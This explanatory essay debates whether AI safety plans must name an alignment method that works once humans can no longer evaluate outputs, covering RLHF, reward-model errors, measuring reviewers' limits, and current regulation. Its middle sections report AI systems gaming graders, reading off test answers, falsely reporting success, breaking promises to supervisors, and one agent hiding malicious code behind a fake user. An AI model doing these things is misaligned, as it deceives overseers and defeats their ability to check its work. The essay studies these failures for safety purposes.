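# Requiring AI safety plans to name an alignment method that works beyond human evaluation

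## Why current alignment training depends on human judgement

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. For today's chatbots and software agents, much of that work happens late in training, when the model can already write fluent text and code. The developer gathers judgements about which of the model's outputs are good and trains it to produce more like those. The judgements come from people or from an AI judge that follows standards people set, so both approaches depend on people being able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

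Current alignment training depends on human judgement, which becomes harder to rely on as developers approach superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at a given task. Several developers publish safety plans that explain how they will keep future, more capable systems safe. People disagree about whether such a plan must name a specific alignment method that still works when humans can no longer evaluate the AI's work.

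### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The basic technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An early demonstration was OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), in which models that learned this way wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had only imitated examples. By January 2022 the company had made RLHF models the default for outside developers. It reported in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that they followed users' intentions much better than its earlier model GPT-3. The procedure has four steps:

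1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person reads them and picks the better one. Picking is easier than writing down a formula for a good answer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. It takes in an answer and returns a score.
4. The original model writes a great many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

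The usual recipe for step 3 turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that a person will prefer one of the answers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's actual choices. The formula has no term for correctness, so the reward model learns what people preferred, and people often disagree. According to Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?*, any two hired raters in OpenAI's 2022 study agreed on roughly 73% of comparisons, and the reward model correctly predicted a person's choice in about 70%.

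Human judgement enters at step 2, and every later step relies on an imitation of it. No person reads most of the answers in step 4. Developers do collect more human feedback as training continues. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaplan, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used new feedback each week to update both the reward model and the assistant.

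Training now also uses other graders, meaning automated processes that score a model's outputs. An AI judge, for instance, may mark each answer against written guidelines. This still depends on human judgement, because people wrote the guidelines and decided the AI judge was good enough by looking at some of its marks and agreeing with them. If they share a blind spot with the judge, checking its marks this way won't reveal it. The exceptions are graders that look up a known answer or run a decisive test, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line.

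### When the judge errs in one direction

Reviewers' systematic errors do more damage to a reward model than their random ones. If reviewers pick the better of two kinds of program 60% of the time and otherwise err at random, a thousand comparisons will almost certainly show a majority for the better kind, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. But if a particular flaw fools reviewers, so that they pick the better kind only 40% of the time, a thousand comparisons will almost certainly show a majority for the worse kind, and the model will learn to prefer that instead. Hiring more reviewers would reinforce the error, because the same flaw would fool them too.

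Suppose a model writes two versions of a 40,000-line billing program. One comes with a note that part of it fails under heavy load. The other looks finished but contains a flaw that lets outsiders read customers' records. Reviewers with a day to check the code miss the flaw and choose the version that looks finished, so training rewards the model for looking finished. Training also removes the flaws that reviewers catch, so those that survive are disproportionately the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this point about AI-written research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that optimising for human approval concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to look.

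The scores won't reveal the problem either. Kaplan found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point. But the reward model itself produces that score, so the score can keep rising despite a mistake that the reward model shares.

*Superalignment*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a more extreme version of the billing program example. A superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and a human rater has to judge whether the code contains a security backdoor. The rater wouldn't know, so would have no basis for rewarding or penalising the system. Aschenbrenner saw early signs of this problem in what labs paid for ratings, which rose within a few years from a few dollars for casual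 workers to around $100 an hour for expert questions.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and ground truth

How worrying this is depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies for its field, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

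Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People recognise a photograph of a bus without trouble, though hardly anyone could specify what makes it one. The dangerous cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted a "luminiferous aether" that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Later experiments could expose that error, but a developer that wrongly judges a powerful AI to be safe may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

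In such cases, reviewers lack ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the system or judge under test. The flaw in the billing program exists even if nobody finds it, but a grader can't use a fact that nobody knows. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) rates most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about later ones. One reason evhub gives is that a person can directly check a transcript from a less capable system, but nobody has a way to get ground truth about a system smarter than its overseers.

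### Honest error, gaming and scheming

A bad output can get past the judge for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is honest error. The model that wrote the billing program may have produced the best program it could, without trying to influence the reviewers.

In gaming, by contrast, the model pursues a high score in a way that it can tell is not the task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one as its teacher. On maths problems, one copy noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it every time, which bypassed the weak teacher the experiment was meant to study. On a coding task, a copy ran the code against some tests and read off the answers it had to predict. Anthropic's staff caught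 and disqualified these entries, but they had chosen an unusually well-defined problem with a single objective measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for a harsher setting, impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested whether training itself teaches models to care about the grader. They took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers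 honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot kept its promise mostly when it had learned that doing so scores well. These models were unfinished, so the results shouldn't be taken to describe a product, but they do suggest that more training of this kind makes behaviour depend more on what the grader rewards. The method had to be indirect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues the developer's intention whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends.

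A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and a good score is at most a means to it. Bowkis and colleagues use this broad definition, under which a model can occasionally cheat on a test without being a schemer. Some other researchers reserve the word for a model that behaves well in training to gain power later. Scheming is hard to distinguish from gaming in practice, since a model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid modification, and Højmark and colleagues' measurement does not separate the two. A better judge would correct honest errors and leave less room for gaming, but it might do little about a schemer, which could satisfy that judge too while waiting for a chance to pursue its objective.

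### Aligning a model and showing that it is aligned

Establishing that a model will behave as intended is a separate job from making it do so, and in some ways a harder one, because nobody can measure alignment directly. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, a developer can't safely put a powerful AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, experiments on models they have deliberately made misaligned, and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what these results imply for the real system, and that judgement is itself a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. A model that seeks the grader's approval may also do very well on alignment tests, because those tests are graded too.

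Here, a "named method" is a specific mechanism that a safety plan says will align an AI, or show that it is aligned, above the limit of human evaluation. That limit is the capability level, for a given kind of task, above which people can no longer reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. The term covers both aligning and checking because a training method might work without anyone being able to know it, and a good checking method might show only that no training method has worked so far.

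### Where the demand came from

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI stated that people would not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms the best experts at nearly all tasks. The company set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, gave it four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level. OpenAI planned one line of work on a training signal for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and separate ones on validating the result and stress-testing the whole process. OpenAI added in a footnote that solving the problem included producing evidence that would convince the machine learning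 and safety community.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, with Leike complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI moved the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The company reassigned about 25 people. Half a dozen sources told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly. By Kahn's account, they emphasised rigorous testing of models under development much more than working out in theory how to make later ones safe.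 In July 2026 the company reorganised again and placed its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in under two years.

The worry has persisted since the team ended, and one of its bleakest current statements comes from Paul Christiano, an inventor of RLHF. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center, a research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that when asked, in effect, how high the risk was, he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. This is one expert's estimate and doesn't come from an experiment.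 It rests on the same mechanism as the billing program example. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts from the lectures that training gives a model an incentive to score highly, which is not the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation that posted malicious code, covered its tracks, and created a fake user to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable.

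The obvious response is to use better graders, which Christiano expects to help only for the next few generations of models. According to Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

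## The case for and against requiring a named method

Some researchers would send back a developer's safety plan if it named no alignment method that works beyond human evaluation. Others think a developer who names a method today is mostly guessing, and would do better to build several safeguards and adjust them as evidence comes in. Still others think no such method exists, so the only honest plan is not to build superhuman AI.

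### The argument for insisting on one

*The Checklist* (2024) is a useful test case because it is unusually frank. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as his best guess at what a developer like Anthropic must do, and noted that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. He divides the work into three periods. In the first, models can't yet do every job that people can do remotely. In the second, they can, but they aren't dramatically superhuman and people can still loosely follow what they do. In the third, they are broadly superhuman and may act faster than people can and in ways that people struggle to understand.

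Bowman calls scalable oversight, a family of methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI, the "central pillar" of alignment work in the first period. He names no method for the last period and deliberately leaves its checklist empty, since he hoped nothing would be left to do. He writes that before that period begins, the developer must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core challenges of alignment, or else achieved a goal almost as difficult, such as corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). He expects AI systems that do research at about human level to do much of that work. He doubts that a developer still facing the big problems in the last period could recover from a major error.

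The plan is therefore least specific where people can no longer check an AI's work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected to this in a comment on the essay. Bowman had listed no concrete research bets that a developer could scope out and test in advance, and Greenblatt suspected that few plausible ones existed. He also feared that if the plan was to solve alignment and then leave matters to governments, someone would by default build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He wanted a plan to include a position on that transition and an argument that the outcome would be acceptable.

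The best reason to side with Greenblatt is that nobody can check an unnamed method. If a developer promises to "apply state-of-the-art oversight" to programs like the AI-written billing program with the hidden security flaw, a reviewer can't design an experiment whose result would count against the promise. If the developer instead plans to have two copies of the model argue about a program's security in front of a human judge, the reviewer can plant flaws in a few hundred programs and count how many the judge finds. If the method does badly, people would learn that before relying on it.

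Bowman himself proposes a similar standard for Anthropic's policy on when to pause training or deployment. He calls it the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for dismissing fears of AI catastrophe. A policy passes if another developer could adopt it and put someone in charge of it who thinks the safety concerns are mostly nonsense, and outsiders could still trust that developer to behave safely, or at least to fail in a very visible way. Bowman applies the test to commitments for the period up to early human-level AI. A promise to solve alignment later would surely fail, because the sceptic in charge could keep it by announcing that the problem was solved.

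Timing strengthens the case for requiring a named method. *The Checklist* assumes that human-level AI, if possible, will probably arrive this decade and could lead to substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. A method takes time to develop and test, and a developer can't wait for a visible failure before starting to look for one, because the reward model's scores may not show the failure.

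These arguments show that a method has to exist and that someone has to test it in time, but they are less convincing as reasons for the plan to name it now. A developer could be working on four candidates and have sensible reasons not to choose among them yet.

Greenblatt's own alternative has the same difficulty. He would aim for AIs that can replace the best human experts without being much smarter than them, and that are trustworthy enough for people to defer to on decisions they can't or don't check. Those AIs would then have more than three years to work out what to do next before anyone had to build something substantially smarter. When another reader asked how he would align even these systems, he answered with a mixture of moonshots and a huge amount of research. He conceded that this was unsatisfying, but said most realistic proposals have a gap at least as large. His plan makes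 alignment easier, because its method would only have to work on AIs whose actions people can still roughly understand. But a reviewer who sends Bowman's plan back for lacking a method would have to send Greenblatt's back too.

### The argument for staying flexible

Bowman also gives the clearest warning against asking for too much detail. He argues that a developer that makes overly specific commitments early on may misjudge where the most important work will be and bind itself to "needless costly busywork". Methods can also go out of date as models change. For instance, a method that relies on reading a model's written reasoning would lose most of its value if later models stopped writing their reasoning down. A requirement could also lead developers to name methods their researchers don't believe in, just to comply.

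The worry that developers would get stuck with the wrong method seems overstated. OpenAI quickly disbanded its Superalignment team despite its public promises. That is only one case, but it suggests that developers are more likely to drop a safety commitment than to get stuck with it. The worry about empty compliance is more serious, and any workable requirement has to address it.

Anthropic gave a broader argument for flexibility in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios for how hard the problem might turn out to be:

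- **Optimistic:** safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient.
- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** nobody can reliably control an AI much more capable than its makers, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic didn't know which scenario it was in, so it favoured a range of research that would be useful in several of them. In the pessimistic scenario, it saw its job as gathering evidence that the problem was unsolvable and raising the alarm. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but a developer that plans to adjust as evidence arrives needs that evidence before the danger arrives. Anthropic itself acknowledged that this might not happen, because the most pessimistic scenarios might look just like optimistic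 ones until very powerful systems exist.

In practice, the flexible approach means layering safeguards. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Bowman compares a developer to a child bowling for the first time, with bumpers along the gutters to make up for poor aim. The developer's bumpers are largely independent ways of detecting that a model is misaligned, such as examining its internals, trying to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and monitoring it after release. When one of them reveals a problem, the developer goes back, finds the cause and retrains the model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argued for a similar approach, "defense in depth", in which several safeguards would have to fail at once to cause an incident. It also argued for learning from the gradual release of real systems.

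How much protection layered safeguards give depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which misses a given kind of misbehaviour 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five will fail together about 0.03% of the time. But suppose people can't recognise the misbehaviour in 5% of cases, and all five safeguards depend at some point on a person recognising it. Then the combined failure rate is at least 5%, over 150 times higher, and a sixth safeguard of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

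Bowman proposed bumpers for early human-level systems, where that shared weakness is probably small and the approach looks sound. Extending it to superhuman AI is harder to justify. Layered safeguards can still work beyond the limit of human evaluation, but at least one of them would have to work without a person recognising the bad output. A plan that identifies that safeguard has named a method. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. One of its separate principles is to seek safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, so it doesn't treat layering as sufficient by itself.

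### The argument for not building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI, thinks the flexible approach and the demand for a named method both assume too much. Four members of its governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, state flatly that nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values. They give several reasons:

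- Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and no one can set those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal.
- Developers haven't solved much easier problems. People can still talk current models into producing forbidden outputs, and the models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their makers' best efforts.
- Much harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

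They add that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, because regulators of nuclear power and other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

They propose a halt that the United States and China would lead and enforce worldwide. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. By the estimates they cite, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit, so the ban would cover new models that are well behind today's best. Inspectors would monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

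Many others support MIRI's general idea, if not its details. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports doing so. Developers would presumably need some method to meet the conditions for lifting the ban.

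The failures that Scher and colleagues list are real and are good evidence that no method works reliably today, but they are weaker evidence that nobody will find one before superintelligence arrives. Scher and colleagues support that second claim with what they call general intuitions and don't try to defend it in full. The case for a halt doesn't require certainty about that claim, though. If the chance of failure is substantial and the failure would be permanent, it is enough that nobody can show that a method works.

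A halt is also hard for any single developer to promise. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. It also acknowledges that the political will for the full agreement does not yet exist. A developer can still commit to stopping its own work, and Anthropic already says in its pessimistic scenario that it should if the problem proves unsolvable. But MIRI wants developers to stop until someone shows that alignment is feasible, while *Core Views* has Anthropic continue its research until the evidence shows that it isn't.

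### A conditional requirement

A reviewer can draw on each of these positions by asking the developer to name a candidate method, state the range over which it should work, and explain what the developer will do if it fails. The developer can name more than one candidate, and none has to be final.

For the billing program, the plan might name a debate between two copies of the model in front of a human judge. It might claim the method works for programs of up to 50,000 lines in common programming languages, and make no claim for longer programs or for languages that the AI invented. It would then define failure, for example as judges missing more than one planted flaw in twenty. If the method failed, the developer would stop using the model for code that handles customers' records, and wouldn't train a more capable successor until another method had passed the same test. These figures are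 only illustrative, and choosing defensible ones would be much harder.

This version of the requirement addresses most of the case for flexibility. A developer may switch methods when the evidence changes, as long as it publishes what changed and why. It can and should keep its bumpers, because the candidate method may fail. Someone who agrees with MIRI can also accept the requirement, even though they expect every candidate to fail and the developer to end up stopping.

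Empty compliance remains a problem, but the commitment on failure discourages it, because a developer that names a method it doesn't believe in has committed itself to stopping when the method does badly. This only works if outsiders can see the test results and have some way to enforce the commitment. Developers are also most likely to resist this part of the requirement, since a competitor may carry on after they stop.

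### What current rules require

The main rules in force or agreed so far don't require a developer to name an alignment method. They focus on assessing risks, applying controls and checking that the controls run.

The European Union's code of practice comes closest. AI companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. Those companies must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For loss of control, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The company must then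 estimate when its model will reach that level and give a "high-level description" of the safeguards it would need.

A company that signs the code therefore has to write something about how it would keep a more dangerous model under control. One sentence about stronger monitoring might be enough, because the code gives only examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data and monitoring outputs, and doesn't require any of them to work when people can't judge the results.

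The code is stronger on the other parts of the conditional requirement. Before releasing a model, a company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the planning horizon is short. In its report on a model, a company must describe the techniques and new safeguards it intends to use over roughly the next six months, and its regular review of the whole framework covers the next twelve months. The drafters say they don't prescribe methods because working out the most effective ones "remains an evolving challenge".

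*California SB 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, applies its main duties to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This compute threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. These developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. The law counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, but a developer can cover all ten subjects without explaining how it would align a model that people can't evaluate.

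The California law may even encourage vagueness. A large developer must comply with its own published framework and must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Naming a method and a failure threshold therefore gives the state much more to enforce than promising appropriate safeguards does. A developer can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

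The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to write a safety and security protocol describing their protections, cybersecurity and testing procedures, but did not require them to name an alignment method. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

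The newest of these documents is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

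Monitoring alignment requires a way to measure it, which the accord leaves to each company. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that they are, even if the controls depend on human reviewers who can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones.

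Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. Under the present wording, enforcement would make the companies carry out their audits, but it wouldn't make them name a method.

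## Finding and stating the point where human evaluation fails

A developer that names a method also has to say at what point it will be needed, which means estimating the limit of human evaluation before its models reach that limit. Without a measurement, nobody would know when to act on a promise to switch methods "once human review becomes unreliable." A useful estimate covers one kind of task and one kind of reviewer. It gives the reviewer's time and tools, and the level of model capability at which that reviewer would miss too many errors.

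### One model, many limits

A single model can be below the limit on one task and above it on another. A reviewer can check the invoice totals of the AI-written billing program in minutes by running it on last year's accounts. Checking that no outsider can read customers' records is much harder, because the reviewer has to think of the ways an outsider could get in. Whether the design will still suit the company in five years is a fuzzy question, and good engineers may disagree about it.

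Disagreement of that kind can make a limit impossible to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans on lung cancer. Their scores for the same plan differed by more than the scores of the two kinds of AI agent being compared. Poor rater training may partly explain this. But if experts can't agree on which outputs are bad, there is no error rate to measure, and a developer should admit that human approval is weak evidence on that task at any level of capability.

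The limit also depends on who is reviewing and for how long. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors looked for bugs deliberately inserted into code. They took a median of 50 minutes and still caught far fewer than AI critics did. The paper attributes this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, then to the difficulty of the tasks. Security specialists with a week would presumably have done better, but these contractors were representative of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT. A developer should therefore measure how well its own reviewers perform.

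People also skip checks they could in principle do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. One said no human reviewer would have opened the raw code where the AI reported a problem, though the problem, if real, would invalidate the paper's core data. Another scientist thought the AI was right about some code but couldn't be certain without having read all of it.

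### Measuring what reviewers miss

A developer can estimate the limit in five steps:

1. Choose task families, grouping tasks by what the reviewer has to check. "Security of payment code" is narrow enough to be useful. "Coding" isn't, because good results on easy tasks would hide bad results on hard ones.
2. Plant known errors in some outputs, keep a record of them, and leave other outputs alone.
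3. Measure how many of the errors reviewers catch, with and without AI help. Assigning reviewers to the two groups at random keeps the comparison fair. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomised 607 reviewers at the medical journal *BMJ* in this way to find out whether training helped them.
4. Repeat this with work from successively more capable models and plot the catch rate against capability. Each model should hide the flaws itself, since flaws of fixed difficulty would reveal little about a stronger model.
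5. Fix the catch rate below which human approval no longer counts as evidence.

The second step takes more work than it seems to. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The AI systems found nearly all of the first set because the errors were too basic, and it took several rounds to make them subtle enough. Many of the better ones were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The best system then caught 71 of the 100, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. The same procedure would work with human reviewers.

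The untouched outputs reveal false alarms. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but they are common enough to matter. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 263, so about one in six was a false alarm.

Both rates are necessary for the fifth step, because together they determine how much an approval is worth:

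odds of a flaw after approval = odds before × (share of flawed outputs approved ÷ share of sound outputs approved)

Suppose 10% of billing programs have a serious flaw. If reviewers reject 80% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones, an approved program has about a 2.4% chance of being flawed. If they reject only 40% of the flawed programs and 30% of the sound ones, the chance is 8.7%, so the review has achieved very little. If they reject both kinds at the same rate, approval provides no information, and if they reject sound programs more often than flawed ones, an approved program is more likely to be flawed than an unreviewed one. A sensible cut-off comes well before the two rates are equal, and should be stricter where a missed flaw would do more harm.

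With numbers like these, the developer could be specific. In an invented example, its security engineers, given two days and an AI assistant, caught 92% of the flaws planted in billing programs written by its previous model and 85% of those in programs written by its current model. The developer would stop counting the engineers' approval as evidence once the catch rate fell to 75%, which it would expect two generations from now if the decline continued at the same pace. Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend, though, and even with 200 planted flaws per model, each catch rate would have a margin of error of around five percentage points.

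Capability is also only a rough predictor of how easy a model is to supervise. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of medical records, using a rule that sent some of each agent's answers to a human. Working alone, two agents had almost the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first agent's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. The researchers set the target first, chose the review rule on one set of cases, and then tested it unchanged on cases they had held back. A developer could repeat that procedure for every new model instead of trusting the curve.

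AI help raises the limit of human evaluation much more on some tasks than on others. It clearly helps with bugs in code. But *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes three AI reviewers that examined instruction files for coding agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about these files that experts confirmed, and the AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. The scoring was strict, but the pattern is plausible because the AI reviewers concentrated on formatting and broken references, while people more often noticed that something was missing or unjustified. A developer can't assume that an assistant that helps with code will help as much with a research conclusion.

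### How planted errors mislead

Whoever plants the errors has a lot of control over the result. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that almost every AI reviewer caught more errors in astrophysics and machine learning papers as the errors became more blatant. The better reviewers found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. A developer that wants a high limit has an incentive to plant easy errors, so someone outside the company should plant the errors.

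Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Litvak doesn't know how well the 100 errors match those in real papers, and the match is probably worse for AI-written work. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes" that don't resemble human ones. In their example, an AI system doing research writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see what is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, or to think of planting it. A model's own flaws will also tend to be harder to spot than planted ones, because they have already survived training.

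Studying natural errors helps find the point where human evaluation fails. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), OpenAI's critic models found mistakes in training data that people had earlier rated flawless. Such results show that reviewers missed errors, but they can't show how many remain.

Boredom can also make reviewers miss errors. Litvak's papers had ten planted errors each, while a reviewer of a good model might see hundreds of sound outputs before a bad one. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI errors become rarer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found something similar in an experiment with an AI reviewer, which checked more when told that errors were more common. To measure ordinary vigilance, a developer would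 have to add a few flaws to the normal workload over several months without telling reviewers when.

Better planting can't make the test cover errors that nobody can understand, because someone has to understand an error to plant it. A low catch rate is therefore good evidence that reviewers have failed, but a high one is weaker evidence that they are coping. It is safer to assume that the real limit is lower than the measured one.

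### Modelling the gap between overseer and overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how oversight deteriorates as a model pulls ahead of its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. In the plain Elo formula, the Guard's chance of winning depends only on how many points the Houdini is ahead:

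P = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A 400-point gap makes the exponent 1, so P is 1/11, or about 9%. The Guard wins about 24% of games at a 200-point gap and about 1% at an 800-point gap.

Engels and colleagues give each model a separate rating for each role in each game, and the gap in this formula is the difference between the two players' ratings in that game. They fit a line that predicts each rating from the model's general capability. The line is flat while a model is too weak to play, rises while extra capability helps, and flattens again once the model plays as well as anyone can. Separate ratings let them avoid assuming that extra capability helps both sides equally or that neither side has the easier job. Using the gap in general capability directly would require both assumptions, and weak overseers would then have little hope.

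The Guard's chance of winning can depend heavily on how much general capability helps each player in the game. For example, a game might favour the Guard by 200 points when both players are equally capable. If both ratings rise point for point with general capability, a Houdini that is 400 points more capable will be only 200 ahead in the game, and the Guard will win 24% of the time. If extra capability doesn't help the Houdini at all, the Guard will keep its 200-point lead and win 76% of the time, however capable the Houdini becomes.

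Engels and colleagues fitted the lines using up to 14 language models in four games:

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from extra capability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly the killer | Both, the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | The judge only | 51.7% |
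| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both, the attacker more | 10.0% |
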